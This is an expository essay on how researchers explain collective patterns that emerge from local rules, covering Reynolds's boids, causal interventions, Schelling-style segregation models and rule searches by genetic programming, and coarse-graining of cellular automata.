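# Explaining Collective Behaviour That Emerges from Local Interactions

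## What it means to explain a pattern that no agent planned

Collective behaviour is patterned activity in a group whose members respond mainly to what is near them. Starlings wheel in a flock, cars bunch into a jam on an open road, and neighbourhoods sort by race or income, though no bird, driver or household set out to produce the result. Biologists, sociologists, physicists and computer scientists study such patterns, often with computer simulations. In all these fields, a person can know exactly what each member does and still be unable to explain why the group behaves as it does.

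### Reynolds's flock

The standard example comes from computer animation. The obvious way to put a flock on screen was to script each bird's path by hand, which was tedious and made it hard to keep the birds from flying through one another. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, tried something else: program one bird, make many copies and let them fly. He called the simulated birds boids. Each boid steers by three rules, here in his order of priority, with the names now in common use in brackets:

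1. Collision avoidance (separation): avoid hitting nearby flockmates.
2. Velocity matching (alignment): match the heading and speed of nearby flockmates.
3. Flock centring (cohesion): stay close to nearby flockmates.

Each rule produces an acceleration, and a boid's total acceleration is limited. The program adds the accelerations in order of priority until it reaches the limit, so a boid in danger of a collision can briefly stop steering toward the flock. "Nearby" means inside a sphere around the boid, and closer flockmates count for more. None of the rules specifies a leader or the shape of a flock, yet boids released near one another soon head the same way at about the same speed. Small flocks merge into larger ones, and a large flock can split to pass an obstacle.

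A boid is an agent, meaning anything that senses part of its surroundings and acts on what it senses. Birds, robots and simulated households are agents too. A boid's three rules together make up its local rule, which is what an agent does given only what it can sense or learn nearby. The boids' common heading is a collective pattern, a regularity of the group. The pattern is emergent because it arises from the agents' interactions and appears in no single agent's rule. Reynolds's program is an agent-based model because it specifies the agents and their local rules, and running it produces the pattern.

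The restriction to nearby flockmates mattered a great deal. An earlier version drew every boid toward the centre of the whole flock, so the members of a scattered flock all converged on that centre at once, which looks nothing like flocking. Although Reynolds wrote the rules, he could not foresee what a given run would show, and as deadlines approached he complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own".

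### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use "emergent" in two senses. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. A weakly emergent phenomenon is unexpected given the lower-level principles, but may well follow from them. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, sees no scientific use for strong emergence. He writes that a causal power of the whole that does not come from its parts would be "uncomfortably like magic", and that defenders of strong emergence kept citing the same papers as scientific evidence, most of them about 25 years old. A flock of boids can be explained without strong emergence, since every movement follows from the program and the starting positions.

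Bedau's definition of weak emergence is stricter than Chalmers's. A state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules governing the parts, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulating the system step by step. He means this as a fact about the system, whereas emergence on Chalmers's definition depends partly on the observer. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would still have to work through the steps.

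Reynolds's surprises fit the looser definition well. It is harder to tell whether his flocks meet the stricter one, because failing to find a quicker method than simulation does not show that none exists. Mathematicians have proved that none exists for some systems. For most of the groups that people study, researchers run the simulation because they have no quicker method.

### Four questions about one flock

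Someone who asks why a flock turned may be asking any of four questions. They may want to know which local rule the birds follow, or how that rule produces a coordinated turn when many birds follow it. They may want to know which bird or event set off that particular turn. Or they may want to know whether there is a simpler account of the flock as a whole that leaves out the individual birds. People often confuse these questions, and a good answer to one can leave the other three unanswered.

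A simulation that looks right is weak evidence that its rule is correct. Reynolds suggested that biologists could test a theory of flocking by programming it and comparing the simulated motion with real motion. This can help reject a theory but does little to confirm one because different models of moving animals produce similar group patterns, as Mann (2011) points out in *Bayesian Inference for Identifying Interaction Rules in Moving Animal Groups*. Reynolds's boids are an example. He reported that a turn travels through a real flock three times as fast as the birds' reaction times would imply, perhaps because birds see the wave coming and time their own turn to meet it. Boids that respond only to close neighbours cannot do this, and he conceded that his model suits a herd, or a school of fish in murky water, better than a flock of birds.

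Evidence about the rule has to come from the individuals, through detailed records of how each animal moves relative to its neighbours and, better still, experiments that change what one animal can sense. The review *Understanding how animal groups achieve coordinated movement* (2016) says that models help with general principles but cannot replace data from real groups. Even good records can fail to reveal part of a rule for as long as the group holds one formation. Mann tested his statistical method on simulated animals whose rules he already knew. While the group circled in a ring, he could recover how strongly the animals attracted one another and aligned, but not the distance over which they interacted.

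Investigators use simulation to study how a known rule produces the pattern. They remove or alter one part of the model and check whether the pattern survives. Reynolds did this when he made his simulated birds, called boids, steer toward the centre of their nearby flockmates instead of the centre of the whole flock. He found that flocking depends on a limited view, which holds for boids whether or not any living bird uses their rules.

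Finding the cause of a particular turn is easy in a simulated flock and hard in a wild one. Reynolds's flock model is deterministic apart from its random starting values, which the program can reproduce exactly, so anyone can replay a run with one boid held to its old course and see whether the flock still turns. Researchers can't replay a real starling flock's flight, so they have to explain its turns using a causal model and whatever observers recorded.

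Finally, a group-level account might describe the flock by a few quantities, such as the position of its centre, its average heading and how tightly it packs, and predict its next move from those alone. The test of such an account is how well it predicts runs that were not used to build it, including runs in which someone has interfered with the flock. Simulation does not by itself provide this kind of account and can even make one harder to find. Bedau warns that a derivation by simulation contains too much accidental detail for anyone to survey, and that it can obscure a simpler explanation that would hold across many starting conditions and many different rules.

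### Two birds and a hawk

Suppose that two birds, A and B, keep turning at the same moment. B may be copying A, or both may have seen a hawk. A structural causal model makes the difference exact. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) describes such a model as a set of equations, one for each variable, each determining its variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Unlike in ordinary algebra, the two sides of an equation can't be swapped. If B = A represents copying, then A's turn causes B's, and not the reverse.

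Let A equal 1 in any second when bird A turns and 0 otherwise, and define B the same way for bird B. Let H equal 1 when a hawk is in view, which happens in one second out of ten, and 0 otherwise. In the hawk model, A = H and B = H. In the copying model, B = A, and A turns for reasons of its own, also in one second out of ten. Under either model, an observer recording the turns would see both birds turn in 10% of the seconds and neither turn in the other 90%. More of these records would not distinguish the models, because both assign the same probability to every possible record.

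An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. In Pearl's notation, do(A = 1) replaces the equation for A with A = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Under the copying model, B still equals A, so B turns. Under the hawk model, B depends only on the hawk, so B turns one time in ten, as before. A third possibility is that A copies B. This model predicts the same result as the hawk model when someone makes A turn, and a different result only when someone makes B turn.

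| What is going on | A turns unprompted: chance that B turns | Someone makes A turn: chance that B turns | Someone makes B turn: chance that A turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| A copies B | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Both respond to a hawk | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The hawk produces confounding, in which a common cause makes two things occur together although neither affects the other. Pearl argues that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding in observational data. The investigator has to add some assumption about what causes what. Even recording the hawk may not be enough, because if A watches for hawks and B copies A, the notebook will contain the same pattern of hawk, first turn and second turn as when both birds see the hawk themselves.

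A copier must move second, so a time lag between two animals' movements can suggest which one is copying. Sridhar, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring social influence in animal groups across multiple timescales*, used lags in this way on recordings of golden shiner fish and homing pigeons. For each pair, they found the delay at which one animal's heading best matched the other's, discarded delays of a sixth of a second or less, and counted the earlier animal as the leader. The procedure is sound for measuring influence as they define it, which is this lagged correlation. It gives weaker evidence of copying, because a bird with a better view of a hawk also turns first. Reynolds noted that an animator could send every boid a new target direction, delayed according to its position. A viewer would then see a turn that appeared to spread from a leader, although a script had set the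 timing. Sridhar and colleagues also found that the distribution of influence depended on the length of the recording window. Influence was spread fairly evenly through the group over windows of a few seconds, while a few individuals dominated over a minute.

Intervening on a real bird is difficult because the intervention must directly affect only that bird. A loud bang beside one bird will not work if another hears it too. Reynolds remarked that experiments on natural flocks are difficult and likely to disturb the behaviour under study. Much of the appeal of a simulated flock is that a programmer can change one bird's heading without directly affecting the others.

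Interventions concern what happens in general, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one episode if one thing had been different. Suppose that bird B turns whenever bird A turns or B sees a hawk. Making A turn then makes B turn every time, and keeping A straight leaves B turning only when it sees a hawk, so in general A has a large effect on B. But on an occasion when both birds saw a hawk and turned, B would have turned even if A had flown straight, so A's turn made no difference to B.

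A choice can also make no difference on average but change the outcome in a particular case. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads instead of tails does not change your expected winnings, but on this flip tails would have won you $10,000. They add that counterfactual claims usually need stronger assumptions than interventional ones, and that these are often untestable because even a randomised experiment never shows the same individual under both conditions at once.

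Flocks pose a further problem for the usual methods, many of which assume that treating one individual does not affect another's outcome, which statisticians call no interference. Wang and colleagues give vaccination as a case where this assumption fails, because a person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. It fails by definition in a flock, because the birds respond to one another. If an experimenter frightened half the birds and compared them with the other half, there might be no difference, because the second half had followed the first. Researchers therefore have to compare whole flocks or include the neighbours in each bird's equation. Where birds A and B respond to each other, the equations also have to specify times, so that A's heading now depends on B's heading a moment ago.

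### From one model to a group

Reynolds's rules are a symbolic model, meaning a rule, program or equation that a person can read. Many artificial agents have no such model. Their policy, the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does, is often a neural network, which encodes the policy in a large number of numerical weights. The policy is often trained by trial and error. The agent receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to earn more. The reward shows what the training favoured but not which rule the network learned. Finding the local rule is therefore a research problem, whereas the rules for boids can be read in a minute.

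Explainable AI comprises methods meant to help people understand why an AI system produced an output or took an action. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, divide it into models that are transparent by design and techniques that explain an opaque model after the fact, such as feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one output. They note that these methods were developed for static models and are poorly suited to systems whose decisions build on one another over time.

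Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Features to Actions*. On an ordinary classification task, attribution methods ranked the inputs consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers then studied language-model agents that carry out a task through a series of steps and calls to software tools. Using attribution, they could identify which broad kinds of behaviour went with success over many runs, but not reliably what had gone wrong in a particular failed run. A second language model did better by checking the log of each run against a list of requirements, without knowing how the run had ended. Agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. This is an association and may not be causal, since a hard task might make an agent both lose track and fail.

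The gap between a model and what people want explained grows when an agent acts over time, and it grows again when there are several agents. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish a model, which is the neural network alone, from the system around it, which may add tools, memory or further models. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the causal steps inside a network, gives explanations of the model, but systems are what act in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note in particular that groups of AI agents may have emergent properties that an analysis of the individual agents explains badly. They compare such groups to a flock of birds or a well-functioning marketplace.

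They offer the flock as an illustration without working it through, but Reynolds's experience supports them. He had a complete, readable account of every agent, which interpretability researchers would like to have for a neural network, and he still had to run the program to learn what the flock would do. This limit is practical, however. If the pattern is only weakly emergent, it is determined by the agents' rules together with who can sense whom, where each agent started and what came in from outside. Even a faithful explanation of a single network contains none of those last three things.

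## Residential segregation and the many rules that can produce it

Reynolds knew the rule his simulated birds followed because he had written it. Someone who asks why a city is segregated has to work back from the pattern to the rule. The pattern is easy to measure. *SocioVerse2* (2026) gives Chicago's Black–White dissimilarity index in the 2010 census as 0.835, on a scale from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete separation. The rule behind the pattern might concern the neighbours people want, the homes they can afford, or the tenants landlords accept. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling showed that even mild preferences about neighbours could produce strong segregation.

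### Schelling's model

Schelling used dimes and pennies on a checkerboard, as Zhang (2004) recounts in *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation*. Researchers now usually run the model on a computer:

1. Scatter households from two groups at random over a grid, leaving some squares empty.
2. Give each household a tolerance threshold, which is the smallest share of its immediate neighbours that must belong to its own group.
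3. Move each household whose share is below the threshold to an empty square.
4. Repeat until nobody wants to move or the pattern settles.

Epstein (2023) notes in *Inverse Generative Social Science* that segregation results even when households ask for as few as one like neighbour in four.

Readers can work through a smaller version by hand. Twelve homes stand around a circular street, so home 12 is next to home 1. Each household has four neighbours, two on each side, and is content if at least two of them belong to its own group. Two discontented households from different groups may trade homes if the trade leaves both content. At first, groups A and B alternate, so every household has exactly two neighbours from its own group and nobody wants to move. Then the households in homes 6 and 7 trade places for a reason unrelated to their neighbours.

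| Event | Homes 1 to 12 | Discontented homes | Average share of like neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B A B A B A B A B A B | none | 50% |
| 6 and 7 trade by chance | A B A B A A B B A B A B | 4, 6, 7, 9 | 42% |
| 4 and 9 trade | A B A A A A B B B B A B | 2, 11 | 58% |
| 2 and 11 trade | A A A A A A B B B B B B | none | 75% |

The street is now completely segregated, and four of the twelve households have no neighbour from the other group. No household wanted this; each would have been content with an even mix, which the street had at the start. But each trade also affects the neighbours. When the B household leaves home 4, the B household in home 2 loses a neighbour from its own group and becomes discontented too.

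The outcome depends partly on who moves first. After the chance trade, four trades are possible next. If homes 6 and 7 trade back, the street is mixed again. The other three all lead to two solid blocks.

### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Epstein treats models of this kind as the proper form of explanation in social science. On this view, explaining a social pattern means showing how it could emerge on a human timescale among agents who think in ways that are plausible for people. The motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." A regression that predicts a city's segregation from its average income would not count as an explanation, however accurate, because it does not represent households. Epstein's reason is partly practical, since studying a policy that works by changing what households know or do requires a model that includes them.

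As with simulated flocks, a rule can be sufficient to produce the pattern without being the one that real households follow. Epstein agrees, and treats such a rule as a candidate explanation that has to compete with others. But a 1996 book he wrote with Robert Axtell made a stronger claim, that a pattern is explained once someone has shown a rule to be sufficient to produce it. Chesney, Jaffer and Pasley (2024) quote this claim in *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest* and answer it with the example of a loaded die. Thrown against a suitable slope, the die could land on each face equally often, so its results would match a fair die's even though it is still loaded.

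Many different rules of individual behaviour can produce residential segregation. In one simulation in *Dynamic models of residential segregation* (2009), agents preferred mixed neighbourhoods and moved to improve their own situation, yet the city still split into two uniform areas and most agents ended up far from satisfied. A preference for mixed neighbourhoods can therefore produce much the same pattern as a mild preference for similar neighbours.

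Segregation may also arise without any preferences about neighbours. If only group A could afford homes 1 to 6 on the circular street, and group B took what was left, the final row of the table would look the same. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if the city made all rents equal and assigned homes by lottery as they fell vacant. The street would mix under the price rule, but under the tolerance rule discontented households would start trading again and could undo the mixing.

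### Searching for rules

Since many rules can generate one pattern, Epstein proposes searching for them systematically. In inverse generative social science, the researcher fixes the target pattern and a set of ingredients for rules, and a computer looks for combinations that reproduce the target. The result is a symbolic model, readable at least in principle. Most of these studies use genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs by selection:

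1. Choose a target and a fitness measure, which is a number for how closely a simulation matches it.
2. Choose the primitives, such as "share of like neighbours" or "distance from the present home", and the operations that may combine them, such as addition, division or if–then.
3. Generate a population of random rules.
4. Insert each rule into the agent-based model, run it and calculate its fitness.
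5. Favour the fitter rules and make new ones from them. Mutation changes part of a rule at random, and crossover swaps parts between two rules.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the fitness is good enough or a set number of generations has passed.

Suppose one rule scores a possible home by its share of like neighbours minus its distance, and another by the neighbourhood's age plus its number of empty homes. Crossover might swap the second terms. One offspring would score homes by the share of like neighbours minus the number of empty homes, and the other by age plus distance. Most offspring are useless, but the search can test far more of them than a researcher could write.

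### Recovering a known rule

The natural way to test such a search is to run it on a model whose rule is already known. Greig and colleagues (2023) did this in *Learning Interpretable Logic for Agent-Based Models from Domain Independent Primitives*, using a version of Reynolds's flocking model and a model of how opinions spread.

For the flock, they deleted the function that sets each boid's new velocity and tried to evolve a replacement. They ran the original model with 1,400 boids for 25 steps, which gave 35,000 records of what a boid sensed and what it did next. The search built its rules from 23 general mathematical operations, none of them specific to flocking. It used mutation without crossover, and it preserved variety by keeping many separate populations with occasional migration between them. Fitness was the squared difference between the velocity a rule produced and the boid's true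 next velocity.

After about eight hours the best rule had 21 instructions, several of which did nothing. An automatic simplifier reduced it to a weighted sum of four quantities, rescaled to a constant speed. Because of the rescaling, only the ratios between the weights affect the result. Collecting the terms and dividing by the weight on alignment shows how close the evolved rule came:

| Term | Original rule | Evolved rule |
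|---|---|---|
| Momentum (the boid's own velocity) | 0.875 | 0.874 |
| Alignment | 1 | 1 |
| Separation | −0.094 | −0.098 |
| Cohesion | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
| Constant speed | 5.0 | 4.999 |

The evolved rule also matched the original closely on 1,000 new runs. All nine repeats of the search reached a low error, although they acquired the components in different orders.

This is a good result, but the problem was easier than the one a city poses. The fitness measure compared individual boids' movements and ignored the shape of the flock, so the search did not have to distinguish between different rules that produce the same collective pattern. Greig and colleagues also helped the search by supplying separate averages for close and more distant neighbours, which the original rule required. The only inputs the rule did not need were two counts of neighbours.

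In the opinion model, two agents move toward each other's view if they differ by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of ten repeat searches got stuck. The best rule from the original run reproduced the 0.2 cutoff, but it used an inequality containing the third, fourth and fifth powers of the difference between the two opinions. The researchers had to plot the inequality to see that it was a cutoff. Other runs found accurate rules that used different logic. Someone can therefore have the complete code of a correct rule and still struggle to explain what it does.

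Penalising long rules only partly succeeded in shortening them. When the penalty counted every instruction, the search stopped improving as soon as the penalty took effect. Greig and colleagues suspected that the penalty was removing inactive instructions that later mutations could have used. They then counted only instructions that affect the output, and the search could continue. One opinion rule shrank to nine working instructions, but the flocking rules got no shorter.

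### Evolving households for a mixed city

Gunaratne (2019), in *Evolutionary Model Discovery*, addressed the harder problem of working from the group pattern alone. The target was a city where segregated and integrated areas exist side by side, as in many real cities. Schelling's original rule does not produce this pattern. Hatna and Benenson had earlier extended the model to produce some mixing and had devised a measure called the C-index. It is high when segregated and integrated areas are equally common on the map, and its maximum is one third.

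Gunaratne kept their simulated city and let genetic programming rewrite the formula by which a household scores a possible home. The search had nine primitives:

- the share of like neighbours ("race");
- the share of empty homes nearby ("isolation");
- how often the household had moved before ("moving history");
- the distance from its present home;
- how long it had lived at the location;
- the average and the spread of the neighbours' racial tolerance;
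- the average and the spread of the neighbours' satisfaction.

The search could combine the terms in a formula only by adding and subtracting. Half the households in each group had a threshold of 12.5% similar neighbours, and the other half had a threshold of 83.3%. Each generation contained 50 formulas, each simulation lasted 100 steps, and Gunaratne ran the whole search five times.

Six different formulas tied for the highest C-index, 0.2999, so the search gave no reason to prefer any of them. One formula was race minus moving history plus isolation plus the spread of tolerance, and another left out moving history.

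Gunaratne next asked which factors mattered across all the formulas tried. For each formula, he recorded every factor's "presence", meaning its coefficient. In the formula 2 × race − moving history, race has a presence of 2, moving history has −1 and everything else has 0. He then trained a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, to predict the C-index from these nine numbers. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data and makes its prediction by applying a series of tests, such as whether the presence of race is above zero. The forest averages the trees' predictions.

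The researcher can use the forest to rank the factors in two ways. For permutation importance, the researcher shuffles one factor's values among the formulas and measures how much worse the predictions become. If the predictions hardly change, the forest was not relying on that factor. Gini importance adds up how much the questions about a factor narrow the range of scores within the trees. A further calculation measures the importance of pairs and triples of factors, because a factor may matter only in combination with another.

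The ranking is unclear because the thesis contradicts itself. Its text ranks the spread of tolerance first by permutation importance and moving history second, but its plotted values and the accompanying statistical tests put moving history first, followed by race and isolation.

Gunaratne then wrote three new formulas based on the analysis and ran each, along with the original race-only formula, 100 times at randomly chosen population densities. The best was 3 × isolation + 2 × race − 2 × moving history, which scored significantly higher than the others, but its scores stayed below 0.2, well short of the 0.2999 reached during the search. Some fall was to be expected, since a search that keeps the best of many noisy results will keep some lucky ones. Gunaratne also compared formulas with terms left out. Race alone gave segregated districts with empty borders between them. Isolation and moving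 history without race gave a dense, integrated crowd that never settled. All three together gave a stable mixture.

Gunaratne, Hatna and colleagues (2023) returned to the problem in *Generating Mixed Patterns of Residential Segregation*, this time allowing the search to multiply and divide as well. Epstein, who was one of them, reports that the winning formula was strikingly short:

score of a home = −(moving history ÷ race)

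The top formula's average C-index was 0.3047, close to the maximum. The runner-up, a much longer formula, scored 0.2260, and race alone scored 0.0607. Because the top formula divides by race, an increase in like neighbours affects the score much more when there are few of them than when there are many. If moving history is 0.2, going from 10% to 20% like neighbours raises the score from −2 to −1, while going from 80% to 90% raises it only from −0.25 to −0.22. Epstein did not find the formula intuitive and doubted that a person would have thought of most of the others near the top of the list.

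### From importance to cause

Gunaratne's subtitle describes the method as "automating causal inference". This is partly justified within the simulation, because changing a formula and rerunning the model is an intervention. The importance scores are weaker evidence because they come from formulas that survived selection, and a useless factor in a successful formula gets copied along with it. The forest measures how well a factor's presence predicts fitness in that biased sample. The fresh runs and the formulas with terms left out are better evidence, because Gunaratne chose what to change. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) build their method around such comparisons in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, adding one rule at a time to otherwise matched simulations of households played by language models.

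All of this evidence is about a simulated city, and the experiment used no records of how residents chose their homes. Gunaratne nevertheless concludes that the findings reflect how urban residents think.

An earlier paper, *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior* (Gunaratne, Garibay and Dang, 2018), also concludes too much from a simulation, in this case of ancestral Pueblo farming households in the Long House Valley, in what is now Arizona. In the original model, a household whose land failed moved to the nearest free plot. Evolved rules that favoured good soil and nearby neighbours came closer to archaeologists' estimates of the number of households over time. The researchers wrote that this result "falsifies" the assumption that closeness alone decided where people farmed, but it shows only that the nearest-plot rule fits worse in this particular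 simulation. The real farmers could still have taken the nearest plot if, for instance, the simulation had the soil quality wrong.

The choice of primitives also limits the answer, since a search can't find a cause that isn't among them. Gunaratne mentions affordability and safety as common reasons for choosing a home, but neither was among the nine primitives. Leaving out economic variables was a choice, since Zhang had already extended Schelling's model to include them.

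The findings also changed between the two segregation studies. In the 2019 study, a preference for less crowded areas helped to produce mixing, whereas in 2023 Gunaratne and colleagues reported that a preference for less isolated neighbourhoods might produce a weaker form of mixing. The later search allowed more operations, and a factor's apparent role can depend on what it is combined with. Epstein accepts that the method still involves human design, but says that researchers now design the building blocks instead of the finished rule. Taking the blocks from established theory makes the results easier to defend, but Chesney and colleagues regret that the search then cannot find anything researchers had not thought of.

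Another problem is that the formulas were fitted to a single number. The C-index describes the map but not who moved or how often, so six formulas could tie for first place. Records of household moves might have separated the formulas that include moving history from the one that does not. A near-perfect C-index is therefore weaker evidence for a rule than it seems, and a rule that also predicted a pattern it had not evolved to match would be much more convincing.

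The best rule in the segregation study happened to be short, but the best rules can be long. Epstein describes a search for rules of drinking behaviour that would reproduce alcohol consumption in New York State. The best-fitting rule had square roots nested three deep, and of the top eight rules, the simplest fitted worst.

Chesney and colleagues review earlier work, apply the method to two studies of conflict, and judge it promising for research on organisations. They like that it can fit complicated patterns and that its output can be read as a theory. But they insist that it is exploratory, a way of finding hypotheses that other research must then test. They argue that infinitely many rules can produce any pattern perfectly, so watching a model's output will never settle which rule is right. A rule must also make sense given the situation or some theory about it.

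They also object to significance tests in this kind of work. Anyone who tests twenty random ideas at the usual 5% level should expect one to pass by chance. This counts against Gunaratne's ranking, which relied on many such tests. Simulation makes the problem worse, because a researcher can make a tiny difference statistically significant just by running the model more times.

Epstein had conceded the central point a year earlier. He calls having several working rules "an embarrassment of riches" and compares it to climate science, where researchers use a range of models to map possible futures. He says that choosing among the rules takes new data about individuals or new experiments on them. This is a reasonable defence, but it means we cannot expect the search alone to identify the actual rule.

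Epstein is less willing to concede on robustness. Critics complain that a small change to an agent's rule may change the result completely. Epstein replies that "a small change" has no clear meaning, because nobody has a useful way to measure how far apart two rules are, and that economists have the same difficulty with the formulas they use for people's preferences. He is right that there is no general measure, but a modeller can still remove a single term from a formula and rerun the model. Gunaratne did this to learn what race contributed to the mixed pattern.

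## Cellular automata and the search for a simpler group-level account

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At every step, all the cells update at once using the same rule, which depends only on the states of the cell and its neighbours, so the cells can count as agents, though very simple ones. Researchers who study segregated cities have to guess the rule that households follow, but the rule of a cellular automaton is known exactly. Although this rule is deterministic and fits on one line, the grid's behaviour can still be hard to predict.

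The best-known cellular automaton is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Cells are live or dead, and each has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns such as the glider, a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid, although nothing in the rules describes gliders or movement.

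Elementary cellular automata are simpler. The cells form a single row, each is 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends on itself and the cells to its left and right. Those three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Two of them are:

| Left, centre and right cells now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
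| Centre cell next, under rule 184 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre cell next, under rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule's number is its row read in binary, so 10111000 is rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic. If 1 is a car and 0 is empty road, each car moves one cell to the right when that cell is empty, and otherwise waits.

### Irreducible and undecidable behaviour

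The physicist Stephen Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes by their long-run behaviour. Class 1 automata settle into a steady state, and class 2 automata produce repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 automata produce patterns that look random. In class 4, small structures move and interact against a regular background. Wolfram suggested that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible, which means that no method can find their state after a million steps much faster than running all million steps. Patterns that are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense are irreducible in the same way.

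Undecidability is a related idea with a more precise definition. A question is undecidable if no procedure is guaranteed to answer every instance of it in finite time. The classic example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. The Game of Life and rule 110 are both universal, meaning they can carry out any computation given the right starting pattern. A general method for determining whether a pattern in the Game of Life will ever die out could therefore be used to determine whether any given program will ever stop, so no such method exists.

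These results rule out a procedure that works for every starting pattern, but many particular patterns are easy to predict. A two-by-two square of live cells in the Game of Life never changes, because each live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside them has more than two. Undecidability also depends on unlimited space. A finite grid has a finite number of arrangements, so it must eventually repeat an earlier one, and in principle anyone can run it until it does.

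A system can look complicated without being irreducible. Wolfram based his suggestion of irreducibility on numerical experiments, and when Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they knew of a proof for only one elementary rule, rule 110. They also point out that irreducibility concerns exact prediction, which physicists rarely want. Someone studying a traffic jam, for example, wants to know how long it will last and doesn't need the position of every car.

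### Merging cells into blocks

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules that predict part of what an automaton does. This is coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer states. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, describe the method in full:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
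2. Choose a label for every possible block, giving some different blocks the same label.
3. For every combination of three neighbouring blocks, run the automaton for N steps and label the middle block that results.
4. Check whether combinations with the same three labels always give the same result. If they do, the labels follow a rule of their own, and one step of that rule replaces N steps of the original. If not, try other labels or another block size.

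For the traffic rule, blocks of two cells work if each block is labelled with its number of cars (0, 1 or 2). A block with one car may hold it in either cell, but if the blocks on both sides are empty, the car leaves within two steps from either position. In every other combination of labels, the cars' exact positions also make no difference to the block's next label. The labels follow a readable rule, in which a block passes one car forward if it has any and the next block is not full. This rule preserves the jams but not each car's exact position.

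A label that recorded only whether a block was empty or occupied would fail the check, because an occupied block with empty blocks on both sides ends up empty if it held one car but still occupied if it held two.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some from each of the four classes. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. The researchers suspected that they had failed on these only because they lacked the computing power to search further. There are 65,534 useful ways to put two labels on blocks of four cells, and more than four billion for blocks of five.

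The figure of 240 is a poor guide to how much each simpler rule predicts. Rule 146 looks random, but if we label three black cells in a row 1 and any other three cells 0, the labels follow rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black too. Rule 128 correctly predicts how the large black areas of rule 146 shrink, but gives no information about the finer pattern, where changing a few cells can make a difference that spreads without limit.

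The result for rule 110 is even less informative. That rule can never produce the sequence 01010, so the sequence can appear only in the starting row. The coarse-graining labels this sequence 1 and every other block of five cells 0, so after one coarse step all the labels are 0 forever. This is a correct prediction about an undecidable system, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial. They also found coarse-grainings of rule 110 that lose nothing that matters in the long run, but these simplify the rule less. With blocks of 12 cells, they could drop 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block states.

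There is better evidence that simple large-scale rules are common. Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules using blocks of two cells and two labels. A two-cell block has four possible states, so they tried the same thing on random automata with four states per cell, and succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. The blocks do much better because a short local rule generates their behaviour, which leaves a lot of regularity to exploit. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to describe a flock without describing every bird, although the method requires an exact match, and a real flock is noisy and would need an approximate version.

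### Effective information

One automaton often has several valid coarse-grainings. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which are available and that people choose among them according to what interests them. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wanted a less subjective way to choose. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he scores each description by how much its states affect what happens next. He calls it causal emergence when a simpler description scores higher than the full one.

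The score is effective information. To calculate it, set the system to each of its n states in turn, record the probabilities of the next state, and average them to get a mean outcome. Then measure how far each state's own outcome diverges from that mean, and take the average:

effective information = (1/n) × the sum, over all states, of D(outcome after setting that state ‖ mean outcome)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Each possible next state contributes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the first set to its probability in the second. D is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the probabilities in the first set. The score is zero if every state leads to the same outcome, and highest when each state leads with certainty to a different outcome.

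Consider a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to one of those three, and in state 4 it stays put. If an experimenter sets each state equally often, each state has a mean probability of 1/4 of coming next. Setting state 1, 2 or 3 gives each of those three states a probability of 1/3, which is 4/3 of the mean, so the divergence from the mean is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Setting state 4 gives it a probability of 1, which is four times the mean, so the divergence is log₂4, or 2 bits. The average divergence over the four states is 0.81 bits.

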